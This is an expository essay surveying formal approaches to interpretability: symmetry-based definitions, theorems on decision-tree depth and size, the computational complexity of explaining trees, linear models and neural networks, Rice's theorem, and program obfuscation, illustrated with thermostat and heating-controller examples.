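The theorem also states the converse, that fewer checks are enough only under these conditions. The proof of this part counts rows in a table, so it assumes that the checker goes through the cases one by one. Software that analyzes the text of a program can sometimes use far fewer steps. For example, it can show in one step of logic that "heat if any of the 100 switches is on" and "heat unless all 100 switches are off" are the same rule, without trying $2^{100}$ combinations. This kind of reasoning can also become very hard.

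### Definitions by symmetry

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes a user's ability to predict outputs as "essential (but not enough)". It keeps inference equivariance and adds three requirements. An interpretable model should retain only the information the task requires, its concepts should mean what they mean to the user, and it should belong to a class of models the user can reason about. The paper calls all four requirements symmetries because each specifies something that must stay the same under a certain change.

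Their example for the class of models is XOR, which works like a staircase light that is on when exactly one of two switches is up. They imagine a student who can reason only by adding up weighted inputs. If either switch alone raises the total enough to turn the light on, both together raise it further, so the student can't represent the light being off when both are up. A researcher who can also subtract something when both switches are up can represent the rule. XOR is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

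This conclusion depends entirely on the classes of models that Barbiero and colleagues assign to the two people. A real student could memorise the light's four cases in a minute. The paper doesn't explain how to find the right class for a person, and the class's properties are "assumed to be given".

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) develop the approach into a general procedure. They state premises about a user, derive symmetries from them, and turn each symmetry into a constraint. A model's interpretability score is the amount by which it violates the constraint. In one test, they measured how far the predictions of the language model Qwen2.5 depended on its written reasoning. Qwen2.5 scored above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (the worst violation).

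The main example is a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time or computing power. If a change makes an object rounder to this user, the model's value for "round" must also rise. If a change affects none of the shared concepts, the model's output must stay the same. The output must also depend on the concepts in a way the user can handle.

They express this last condition as a test. For a user who can handle only linear functions, the output at any point must be the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

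$$f(c)=\tfrac12\big(f(c+\delta)+f(c-\delta)\big).$$

If heating counts as 1, doing nothing as 0 and cooling as −1, the thermostat's output at 18 degrees is 0, but the average of its outputs at 17 and 19 is 0.5, so it fails. Another user might think in ranges, with boundaries at 18 and 24. For this user, the output only has to stay constant within each range, so the thermostat passes.

The linear test puts no limit on the number of inputs, so a weighted sum of 400 quantities can pass. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They count these models as satisfying the condition because the map from concepts to tokens is linear. If every concept has a weight for every token, the map has about 1.2 million weights. They also write that even 500 relevant concepts are hard for a person to inspect. One could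 add a premise that limits the number of concepts, but someone would have to choose the limit.

The thermostat and its twin get the same result in all of these tests because the tests apply to the function a model computes. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate why a user's limits matter with a rule that has a thousand conditions, which nobody could process. But if 998 of those conditions are redundant, the rule computes the same function as a rule with two, so it passes whenever the shorter rule does.

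They also compare dozens of existing methods and find that decision trees fail all three symmetries, because nothing in a tree's design ensures that its inputs are human concepts. This criticism is fair for the Ms. Pac-Man tree in *ReShap*, whose numbered features have no known meaning. It is less convincing for a thermostat, whose input, temperature, is a concept people already understand.

### Is a universal definition possible?

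Kevin Murphy writes in his 2023 textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning*, as quoted by Barbiero and colleagues, that there is "no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". The usual argument is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. In their paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues reply that the lack of a formal definition has left the field fragmented. They also argue that a definition can be mathematical and still depend on the user, because most of their symmetries refer to a user.

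Both sides have a point. The symmetries apply to every reader, but they don't determine a program's rating for a particular reader until $h$ has been measured. If Murphy means that no formula can rate a program without information about the reader, the symmetries don't refute him.

The papers claim less than the reply suggests. The 2025 paper calls its definition "not universal". In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which leads to a different but consistent geometry. They also leave open whether their list of symmetries is complete.

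Even a single user may need several definitions of interpretability. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) proposes distinguishing kinds of interpretability by which parts of machine learning people want to explain and which parts they use in the explanation.

### Specifying a real reader

These definitions can guarantee comprehension only if someone writes down $h$ for the people who will read the program. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues assume no direct access to how a person applies concepts, and infer it from examples that the person has scored. They argue that one can check a model against fixed premises without a user study, but that choosing the premises requires one. The division is sensible, but it leaves the harder task, choosing the premises, to user studies.

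One could measure $h$ by asking a person to predict the program's actions, with 40 questions for the thermostat or a random sample of questions for a larger program. The answers would show how well this person can simulate this program, so no score would be needed to predict it.

A fixed $h$ also ignores how reading a program affects the user's predictions. Nobody has a prediction for an unfamiliar program before reading it, and the same person may make different predictions after reading the thermostat program than after reading its obfuscated twin. A better model of the user would be a function $r$ that takes a program's text and returns the predictions the user makes after reading it, so it can return different predictions for the two programs. The interpretability of a program $P$ for that user is then the agreement between $f_P$ and $r(P)$. LINT has this form, with two language models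 in place of $r$.

I don't think anyone can currently write down $r$ for a particular person. It would have to include what the person knows, how long they spend reading and how tired they are. The Java study by Scalabrino and colleagues found that even people who read the same code differ widely.

An approximate $r$ for a group of people and a small language is more realistic. Suppose members of the group get each comparison wrong 2% of the time, and their errors are independent. The thermostat takes at most two comparisons, so their predictions are right at least $0.98^2$, or 96%, of the time at every temperature. For the twin, which takes up to three, the guarantee drops to 94%. Researchers could measure such error rates for each of the handful of constructs in a language like Karel, then test the predicted accuracy on new programs. The independence assumption would probably fail first,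 because someone who misunderstands how a loop works will get it wrong every time.

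## Theorems about program size

Researchers can compute a score based on size without a model of the reader, by measuring a program's lines, nodes or depth. Depth is the largest number of tests the program can make before it chooses an action. The thermostat has depth 2 and its twin has depth 3. Researchers use size more than any other measure of interpretability, and they have proved theorems about when an accurate small program exists and how much a limit on size reduces performance. They can draw conclusions about understanding from these theorems only if they also show that small programs are easy to understand, which the proofs do not establish.

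### When a small tree exists

In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024), Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues ask when a complicated classifier has a small approximation. The approximation is a decision tree built from a set $\mathcal H$ of simple yes-or-no tests. The tree runs one test, branches on the result, and continues until it reaches a leaf with an answer. The classifier also answers yes or no, so for a policy one would take the actions one at a time and ask, for instance, whether the thermostat heats.

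Let $D(\varepsilon,P)$ be the depth of the shallowest tree that disagrees with the classifier on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs, when the inputs come from a distribution $P$. The classifier is approximable by $\mathcal H$ if such a tree exists for every $P$ and every $\varepsilon>0$. It is interpretable by $\mathcal H$ if there is also a single function $f$ with

$$D(\varepsilon,P)\le f(\varepsilon)$$

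for every $P$, once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. How small may depend on $P$. If the inequality holds for every $\varepsilon$, the classifier is uniformly interpretable.

Bressan and colleagues prove that if the tests have a finite VC dimension, there are only three cases, rather than a whole range of rates at which the depth can grow. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the tests can split in every possible way. Either $\mathcal H$ can't approximate the classifier, or it can but no function $f$ limits the depth, or one constant depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

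The rule "heat below 18" isn't approximable if the temperature can be any whole number and trees can only test whether a number is even. Every tree then gives the same answer for 16 and 20, so when half of the readings are 16 and the other half are 20, it is wrong half of the time.

Now suppose each test checks whether the temperature equals one particular value, such as 5 or 6. For any given distribution, a long enough list of such tests covers nearly all the readings, so the rule is approximable. But a tree of depth $d$ can single out at most $d$ temperatures and must give all the others the same answer. If the readings are spread evenly over 1,000 temperatures below 18 and 1,000 from 18 up, getting the error down to 25% takes 500 tests. The number of tests needed grows without limit as temperatures are added, so the rule isn't interpretable by these tests, although a single test of the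 form "below $k$" is enough to compute it.

Bressan and colleagues use a disc as their example. Trees that cut the plane along straight lines can approximate it, but they need more cuts as the inputs get closer to the edge. If no inputs fall in a thin ring around the disc, a polygon whose sides lie within the ring separates the inside from the outside perfectly. When the ring's width is 10% of the disc's radius, an octagon is enough, so eight tests suffice for any accuracy. When the width is 1% of the radius, it takes 23 tests.

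### Why the depth can stay constant

A tree can become more accurate without becoming deeper if its tests become finer. Suppose a thermostat heats below 65 °F, which is 18.333… °C, and the language only allows Celsius thresholds with finitely many decimals. A threshold of 18.3 is wrong for a narrow band of temperatures, 18.33 for a narrower one, and so on. None of these programs is exact. Each has one test, so they all have the same depth even though their constants get longer.

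The general proof uses a majority vote of trees. Suppose that, under every distribution, some tree of depth $d$ is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$, where $\gamma>0$. Then, by von Neumann's minimax theorem, some random mixture of such trees is right with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$ on every input in a given finite set. The majority vote of enough trees drawn from the mixture is right on the whole set. The number of trees $r$ depends on $\gamma$, $d$ and the VC dimension, but not on the size of the set. The vote can be written as one tree of depth $rd$ by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on. Higher accuracy requires a larger set of inputs, and therefore different trees, but not more of them. If no such $d$ and $\gamma$ exist, Bressan and colleagues mix the difficult distributions into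 one on which any proposed $f$ fails.

A constant depth can still be large. If $d=2$ and the vote needs 101 trees, the combined tree has depth 202. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, a tree can test all 100 pixels and store the classifier's output in the leaf. Every classifier of such images, including every neural network, is therefore uniformly interpretable with a depth of at most 100, though the tree may need $2^{100}$ leaves.

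Bressan and colleagues do not address how to find these trees or how long that would take. They extend the theorem from depth to other measures of complexity, such as circuit size. Their conditions require a measure to assign zero complexity to each test in $\mathcal H$, however hard the test is to evaluate. They note that a measure that assigns zero complexity to every program also meets the conditions, although the theorem is then of no interest.

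### Optimal trees for mazes

For policies, Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that small trees can be optimal. Their agent moves on a grid of whole-number points in $d$ dimensions towards a fixed goal, around $k$ box-shaped obstacles whose sides are parallel to the axes. Each move changes one coordinate by 1, costs 1 and always has the same result. In every such maze, some optimal policy is a decision tree with a linear test at each node and a depth of order

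$$\log k+2^d.$$

In two or three dimensions, squaring the number of obstacles therefore only about doubles the depth.

In two dimensions, the construction draws a line along every side of every obstacle, and a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. These lines cut the plane into rectangles, with corners where the lines cross. The main step of Mansour and colleagues' proof is that the agent can always leave its rectangle at a corner without making its path longer, so it is enough to compute the shortest distance from each corner to the goal, which standard algorithms do quickly. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, then compares the total path length through each corner. If one corner is 3 steps away and 10 from the goal, and another is 5 steps away and 7 from the goal, the agent heads for the second, because 12 is less than 13.

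With 100 obstacles there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes at most 16 comparisons (each with the outcomes less, equal or greater), and choosing the corner takes three more. The depth is therefore at most 19, and each test has a clear meaning, but there are about 40,000 rectangles and about as many corners with a stored distance.

The result also holds if each move fails with the same fixed probability and leaves the agent where it was. Mansour and colleagues do not settle whether it holds for other kinds of noise. They suggest that a maze could model drug dosing in intensive care, but the term $2^d$ would then matter. With one dimension for each of ten drugs, the tree might have to compare 1,024 corners.

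The title's claim that there is no trade-off depends on the paper's definition, which counts a tree as an interpretable policy and measures its complexity by its depth. Kohler and colleagues ask how anyone can be sure that such trees are interpretable.

### Depth and reward

Hu and colleagues proved that the best scheduling program of depth $d$ loses at most $\frac{L_V+L_Q}{1-\gamma}c^d$ compared with the best policy. A program of depth $d$ splits the states into regions and picks one action in each. In the proof, they assign each region an action that is optimal for at least one state in it. Because values change only gradually between neighbouring states, this action is nearly optimal in the rest of the region. The losses add up over time, which produces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

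The bound on program size depends on how fast the regions shrink. Hu and colleagues assume that each condition splits a region into two parts, each at most $c$ times the original size, and in the proof, size means diameter. Cutting a unit square through the middle halves its area but only reduces its diameter from 1.41 to 1.12. The scheduling problem has five dimensions, so halving the diameter by cutting each dimension in the middle takes five cuts, an average factor of about 0.87 per cut.

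Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that $L_V=L_Q=1$ and that $\gamma=0.9$. At depth 4, the limit in the experiments, the bound on the loss is 11.5, which is vacuous because the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. Reducing the bound to 0.1 requires a depth of 39, and a full tree of that depth has over 500 billion leaves.

The theorem also compares the program only with the best way of using five summary quantities to choose among five traditional rules. The best possible schedule may be much shorter.

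The shallow programs did much better in practice than this calculation suggests. On one set of problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, their schedules were on average 9.1% longer than the best known ones, compared with 17.0% for a neural network that chose between the same rules. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reward, which arrives only at the end of a schedule and so makes it hard for the network to learn which states are good.

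### What a limit on size costs

A restricted set of models can also outperform the full set for statistical reasons, as Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) explain in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They suppose that someone has marked some models in a large class $\mathcal H$ as interpretable, and they don't define the term themselves. A learner then picks the model with the fewest errors on $m$ training examples, either from all of $\mathcal H$ or from the marked subset.

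The error of the chosen model on new data has two parts. The approximation error is the error of the best model in the set, and shrinking the set can't reduce it. The estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong model because the sample was misleading. It tends to be smaller for a smaller set because there are fewer chances to fit noise.

Suppose $\mathcal H$ contains $10^{12}$ programs, one of them perfect, while the best of 1,000 small programs is wrong 5% of the time. With 200 examples, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an error of at most 0.56 for the program chosen from the large class and 0.38 for the one chosen from the small programs. With 20,000 examples, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.08, so the large class has the better guarantee. Real errors are usually well below such bounds, but the pattern is general. A limit on size may do no harm or even improve accuracy when data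 is scarce, but with plenty of data it reduces accuracy by the amount that the best small program falls short of the best program overall.

Whether the limit increases approximation error depends on which accurate models exist. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off arises when no interpretable model is among the accurate ones. Researchers call the set of all sufficiently accurate models the Rashomon set. In the third case of Bressan and colleagues' theorem, this set always contains a tree of bounded depth. If every model in a large class has a small counterpart that agrees with it on 98% of inputs, the counterpart of the best model loses at most two percentage points of accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues point to work by Semenova and Rudin on a theoretical tool for identifying problems that have simple accurate models.

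Even when a small program exists, finding it can be hard. Dziugaite and colleagues give a textbook example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of conditions joined by "and". No algorithm can learn such rules in this form in polynomial time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, and most computer scientists believe they are not. An algorithm can learn the same rule efficiently if it may write it as a list of up to $(2n)^3$ clauses, where $n$ is the number of yes-or-no inputs. With 20 inputs, that is up to 64,000 clauses, too many for a person to read comfortably.

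Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions hold for any subset of $\mathcal H$, including the set of programs with an even number of characters.

### Small programs that are hard to read

Depth counts every test as one step, no matter how much work it takes. Hu and colleagues' example of a scheduling program has depth 2 and three possible outcomes, like the thermostat. But it contains twelve numbers, all weights or constants in two long sums, compared with two numbers in the thermostat.

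Oblique trees, which test a weighted sum of the inputs at each node, can even encode neural networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). Once the states of the earlier units are known, a linear test of the original inputs determines whether the next unit is on. A tree can therefore test the units one at a time. At the end of a path, the state of every unit is known, and the network reduces to a linear formula.

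*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that oblique trees represent exactly the same functions as locally constant networks, which are networks whose output doesn't change as long as the same units stay on. A locally constant network with $M$ units becomes a tree of depth $M$. *Learning Prescriptive ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a similar theorem for networks that choose between $K$ options. The tree needs one level for each hidden unit and one for each pair of options, so a network with 64 hidden units and 4 options becomes a tree of depth 70.

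The translation is useful in practice. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, train policy networks with standard methods and convert them into programs with if-then-else structures, which they describe as short and effective. But the translation also means that limiting the depth of an oblique tree is much the same as limiting the number of units in a network. If shallow oblique trees are interpretable, so are small networks. That may well be true, but then both are interpretable because they are small, not because of the tree structure. Measuring size by the number of leaves would give a different result, because a tree of depth 70 can have up to $2^{70}$ leaves.

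The maze tree has the same split between depth and total size. An agent's next move depends on one path of at most 19 tests, so a person can check a single move without reading the other 40,000 rectangles. Predicting the agent's behavior across the whole maze is a different task. Kohler and colleagues use running time as the measure for the first task and size in bytes for the second, and they found that the choice of measure changes the ranking. Trees looked more interpretable than networks by running time, but some networks looked more interpretable by size than trees with a similar number of parameters. They also count oblique trees, the kind in the maze theorem, among the equation-based models that people in older user studies found harder to understand than ordinary decision trees.

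Line counts have a different weakness, because authors can pack a lot into each line, as those of the C contest entries did.

### Size within one language

Most of these counterexamples change the kind of test or the style of writing. If both stay fixed, reading a longer program usually takes more of the same work, so size should correlate reasonably well with difficulty.

Some evidence supports this. Kohler and colleagues cite a 1999 article by Nada Lavrač for the finding that people rate models of the same class differently depending on the number of parameters. In the LINT user studies, people rated padded programs lower and did best on the two shortest Karel programs. But the other three Karel programs were about the same length, and the share of correct answers for them ranged from 31% to 66%, so size was little use for comparing them.

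A fixed language also offers a way from size to a comprehension guarantee. The estimate for the thermostat's readers assumed independent errors, but a slightly weaker guarantee doesn't need that assumption. If a reader gets any given test wrong with probability at most $e$, a prediction from a tree of depth $d$ is correct with probability at least

$$1-de.$$

With an error rate of 2%, this gives 92% for a depth of 4 and 62% for the 19 tests of the maze tree. If people get weighted sums wrong 10% of the time, it gives only 60% for a program of depth 4 built from such sums. Both error rates are made up, and real ones can't be derived from the theorems about depth.

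## Theorems about how hard a program is to analyse

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) examines how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model's decision, such as which change to the input would have led to a different output. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another for a given question if the question is computationally easier to answer for that class. This measure therefore depends on what someone wants to know about a program, whereas line counts and depth describe only the program's text.

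Measuring how hard a program is to analyse requires no data and no assumptions about a reader, so it suits proofs. It also gives a separate result for each question, some of them surprising.

### Four questions about a small tree

The models in the paper have yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. For example, a heating controller could have three inputs: whether anyone is home, whether it is cold outside (below 10 degrees), and whether there is frost (below 0).

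```
if home then
    if cold then heat else off
else if cold then
    if frost then heat else off
else off
```

It heats when it is cold and either someone is home or frost could burst the pipes.

The minimum change required is the smallest number of inputs one must flip to change the output. If nobody is home and the weather is mild, the heating is off. Turning it on takes two changes, for instance colder weather and someone coming home. A computer can find the minimum by working from the ends of the branches back to the first test. At each test, it adds 1 to the count for the branch that requires flipping the tested input, then keeps the smaller of the two branches' counts.

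A sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose current values determine the output, whatever the other inputs are. Suppose someone is home and it is mild, so the heating is off. "It isn't cold" is a sufficient reason on its own. The path through the tree also includes the fact that someone is home, which makes no difference when it is mild. To check a proposed reason, one follows every branch that agrees with the fixed values and sees whether they all end in the same action. In the earlier scheduling example, $AO=1$ and $ST=0$ together were a sufficient reason for the rule's choice.

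People usually prefer short reasons, so the third task is to find the smallest sufficient reason. When someone is home and there is frost, "home and cold" is enough for heating, and so is "cold and frost". No single input is enough, so the smallest sufficient reason has two inputs.

Counting completions means fixing some inputs and counting how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a "yes". If we know only that someone is home, two of the four completions lead to heating. With nothing fixed, three of the eight do. If all combinations are equally likely, these fractions are the probabilities of heating.

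### How the answers scale

A program with three binary inputs has only eight input combinations, so we can try them all. With 100 inputs there are too many to try, as there were when checking equivariance input by input, so the analysis is feasible only if a faster method exists. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem's input, which here includes the text of the model.

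A problem is in P if an algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, one can prove that two flips are enough to change a model's output by naming the two inputs and running the model with them flipped. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. For example, a single counterexample proves that a set of inputs is not a sufficient reason.

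The class $\Sigma_2^p$ contains problems of deciding whether some choice meets a condition in every possible case. Finding a small sufficient reason can have this form, because the chosen set of inputs must determine the program's output whatever values the other inputs take. The class #P contains counting problems. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Most computer scientists believe that P is smaller than NP, that NP is smaller than $\Sigma_2^p$, and that #P is harder still. The comparisons between models depend on these beliefs, which nobody has proved.

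Barceló and colleagues call a class of models $\mathcal C_1$ strictly more interpretable than a class $\mathcal C_2$ with respect to a question $Q$ if $Q$ is in a complexity class $\mathcal K_1$ for models in $\mathcal C_1$ and is $\mathcal K_2$-hard for models in $\mathcal C_2$, where $\mathcal K_1$ is strictly easier than $\mathcal K_2$.

The comparison covers three kinds of model. Free binary decision diagrams are like decision trees, but their branches can merge. No path in them tests the same input twice. Linear classifiers output "yes" if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. Multilayer networks are ordinary neural networks with ReLU units.

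| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are hard to analyse because they can compute any logical formula. A single ReLU unit computes "all $n$ inputs are on" by adding the inputs and subtracting $n-1$, and similar units compute "or" and "not". Questions that are hard for formulas are therefore hard for networks too. Decision diagrams are easier to analyse than networks on all four questions, and linear classifiers are easier on all but counting.

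These classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, since a few layers are enough to make the questions hard. For the minimum change, Barceló and colleagues use a finer theory that treats the number of flips as a separate, small quantity. They show that, under a further unproved assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights, networks with $3t+3$ layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with $9t+27$ layers. For $t=1$, this compares 6 layers with 36, but the result does not cover smaller gaps such as 6 layers against 12.

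### Trees against linear models

The order of trees and linear models depends on the question. The heating controller shows why, because it can also be written as a linear rule:

$$\text{heat if}\quad 2\cdot\text{cold}+\text{home}+\text{frost}\ \ge\ 3.$$

This gives the same output as the tree for all eight inputs.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easy in the linear version. Fixing the inputs in order of their contribution, largest first, until the rest can no longer change the result always gives a smallest one. If all three inputs are "yes", cold contributes 2 to the sum and the others contribute 1 each. Cold alone guarantees a sum of 2, which is too little, but cold and home together guarantee 3, which is enough. The inputs to a tree have no such ranking. Checking one set of inputs is quick, but there may be an enormous number of sets to check, and the problem is NP-complete even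 for plain decision trees.

The order reverses for counting, which is easier for a tree than for a linear rule. For a tree, one adds up the inputs that the accepting branches cover. The branch "home and cold" covers two inputs (frost or no frost) and "away, cold, frost" covers one, for a total of three. For a linear rule, one has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which in general is as hard as any problem in #P.

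The hardness is fairly mild, however. If the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can tabulate how many combinations produce each possible sum, and here the sums only range from 0 to 4. Even with large weights, it can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for networks.

The theorems don't reproduce the preference for trees over equations found in the older user studies. Of the four questions, two are equally hard to answer for trees and linear models, one is easier for trees, and one is easier for linear models.

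### Questions about the whole program

All four questions concern a single decision or a partly specified one. Bassan, Amir and Katz ask the corresponding questions about a model's behaviour as a whole in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024). A set of inputs is globally sufficient if their values always determine the output. For the heating controller, only the full set of three inputs is globally sufficient, because each one can change the output in some situation.

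| Smallest sufficient set | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one decision | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| For all decisions | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For diagrams and networks, the global question is easier than the question about a single decision. One decision can have many smallest reasons. If a program takes a majority vote of 21 switches and all of them are on, any 11 switches are a sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 smallest reasons. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set. It consists of the inputs that can ever change the output, so one can find it by testing inputs one at a time instead of searching through sets.

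That test is the hard part for linear rules with yes-or-no inputs. Suppose one input has weight 1 and three others have weights 6, 10 and 15. If the threshold is 17, the small input matters, because 6 and 10 add up to 16 and it can add the missing 1. If the threshold is 20, it never matters, because no combination of the others adds up to 19. With a hundred large weights, nobody knows an efficient way to find out whether such a combination exists. A list of weights therefore makes any one decision easy to explain but can leave it unclear which inputs the rule depends on.

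### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

Two of the heating controller's eight inputs can't occur, because there is never frost without cold. If we exclude them, "there is frost" becomes a sufficient reason for heating by itself. The thermostat's padded twin also has inputs that can't occur. A tool that treats "below 18" and "above 30" as unrelated would wrongly report that the twin sometimes cools a room that is below 18 degrees.

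*Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) adds a detector, a second model that decides which inputs are realistic, and requires explanations to hold only for those inputs. It proves that, under mild conditions, explaining the first model is then at least as hard as explaining the detector. For a decision tree with a neural network as the detector, finding the minimum change goes from P to NP-complete, finding the smallest sufficient reason from NP-complete to $\Sigma_2^p$-complete, and counting from P to #P-complete.

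If the model and the detector are both decision trees, nothing gets harder, because a computer can merge the two trees into one in polynomial time. For linear classifiers, the minimum-change problem becomes NP-complete even when the detector is also linear. One rule can require a sum to be at least a target while the other requires it to be at most that target, so a solver must find a combination of weights that adds up to exactly the target.

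This weakens the good results for programmatic policies. The states an agent can reach depend on its environment and its own actions, and a small tree can rarely describe them. One can still compute explanations that also cover impossible states, but they tend to be longer than necessary, like "cold and frost".

### Votes and sums

Many accurate models combine simple ones. A random forest takes a majority vote of decision trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves that checking a sufficient reason, which is in P for a single tree, is coNP-complete for a vote of trees, even if no tree exceeds a fixed small size. A few deep trees are easier to analyse than many shallow ones, because the work for several questions grows roughly like $m^k$ for $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations of leaves,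 which a computer can handle, but ten such trees have $10^{20}$.

Votes among linear models become hard to analyse with far fewer members. With only two models, checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete and finding the minimum change is NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues need five models to show that finding the smallest sufficient reason is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard.

In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) study models that pass each input through its own function and add the results. People generally consider these models interpretable because each function can be plotted separately. If every input has only a few possible values, finding the minimum change or the smallest sufficient reason is in P, however complicated the functions are, since a computer can try all the values of one input at a time. If the inputs are continuous, even checking a sufficient reason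 is coNP-complete when the functions are neural networks, but it is in P when they are splines, which are smooth curves made of polynomial pieces.

Continuous inputs can also make a question easier. For additive models built from splines, deciding whether an input ever matters is coNP-complete with yes-or-no inputs but in P with continuous ones. In the CartPole line, the other inputs can always bring the sum right up to the threshold, so every input with a nonzero weight matters. In the example with weights 6, 10 and 15, the sum changes in jumps, so the other inputs can't bring it right up to the threshold.

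A small change in what a model outputs can also affect how hard it is to analyse. For additive models made of splines, computing each input's SHAP value (its share of the credit for the output) takes polynomial time if the model outputs a number, but is #P-complete if a threshold turns that number into a decision.

Bassan and colleagues suggest sorting inputs into a few bins or rounding the weights, which makes some of the hard problems feasible to solve. The answers then hold for the rounded model.

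### A language for asking questions

Researchers have defined so many kinds of explanation that writing a new algorithm for each is tedious. In *EXPLAINER* (2026), Arenas, Barceló and colleagues treat explanation as a database problem, in which a user writes a question as a logical formula and general-purpose software answers it.

The older language FOIL already worked this way. Its formulas can express whether the model accepts an input and whether one partly specified input extends another. Arenas and colleagues prove that FOIL is both too weak and too strong, even for decision trees.

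FOIL is too weak to define a smallest sufficient reason. For example, a decision tree might answer "yes" if the first $n$ inputs are all on or the last $p$ inputs are all on. When every input is on, there are two sufficient reasons that can't be shortened, with sizes $n$ and $p$. A formula that recognises the smaller one would have to compare $n$ with $p$, and no single FOIL formula can do this for every pair of large numbers that differ by one.

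FOIL is too strong because users can nest conditions, asking whether there is a setting of some inputs such that, for every setting of others, there is a setting of still others, and so on. The classes P, NP and $\Sigma_2^p$ are the first levels of a series of classes called the polynomial hierarchy. Although some questions about decision trees are easy to answer, for every level of the hierarchy FOIL contains a question about them that is at least as hard as any problem in that level.

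The new language lets formulas compare how many inputs are specified and restricts how users can combine conditions. Software can answer any fixed question in it with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. This holds for every class of models, including decision trees, where it is quick to check whether all completions of a partial input get the same answer. SAT solvers can take exponential time in the worst case, but people have used them to explain tree-based models of moderate size, so problems marked "NP-complete" in the tables can sometimes be solved in practice.

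### Programs in general

The models so far have a fixed number of inputs and always finish. Programs in a general-purpose language such as Python are harder to analyse, because they can take inputs of any length and run forever. Rice's theorem applies to properties that depend only on a program's behaviour. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

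The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm could determine whether any given program ever turns on the heating. For any program $Q$ that has nothing to do with heating, we can write a new program that runs $Q$ and then turns on the heating. The new program turns on the heating if and only if $Q$ finishes, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether $Q$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

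Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can check for all programs whether an explanation is faithful, because behaving as the explanation describes is a property of behaviour. The theorem also rules out computing any score that depends only on behaviour, unless the score is the same for every program. It doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as the number of lines, and it doesn't rule out a tool that checks faithfulness for many programs but sometimes gives up.

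The theorem does not apply to a sufficiently limited language. The thermostat has no loops and only 40 inputs, so one can try them all. Karel programs do have loops, but a grid of fixed size allows only finitely many situations. On an 8 by 8 grid with at most one marker per cell, there are $2^{64}$ arrangements of markers, 64 positions for the robot and 4 directions, or about $5\times10^{21}$ situations. If the robot returns to the same situation at the same point in its program, it will repeat itself forever. An algorithm can therefore answer every question about the program's behaviour on that grid, though it may be too slow to be practical.

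### Programs written to resist analysis

Cryptographers have studied the opposite goal of making programs that nobody can understand. The padding in the LINT tests is a crude attempt at this. The classic work is *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), the journal version of a 2001 paper, which studies efficient procedures for obfuscating any program. Under its strict definition of "unreadable", the obfuscated program must be a "virtual black box", which means that an efficient reader can work out nothing from its text that they couldn't work out by running it.

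Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its text reveals nothing more than running it would. Roughly, their counterexample is a program with a secret password and a secret reply. If it receives the password, it returns the reply. If it receives the text of another program, it runs that program on the password and outputs "yes" if the result is the secret reply. Anyone who has the program's text, even in obfuscated form, can feed the program to itself and get a "yes". Someone who can only run it has no text to feed in and practically no chance of guessing the password, so they can't tell it apart from a program that never gives the reply.

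The theorem shows only that the text of some artificial programs always reveals a particular fact, so it doesn't imply that a reader who tries hard enough can understand every program.

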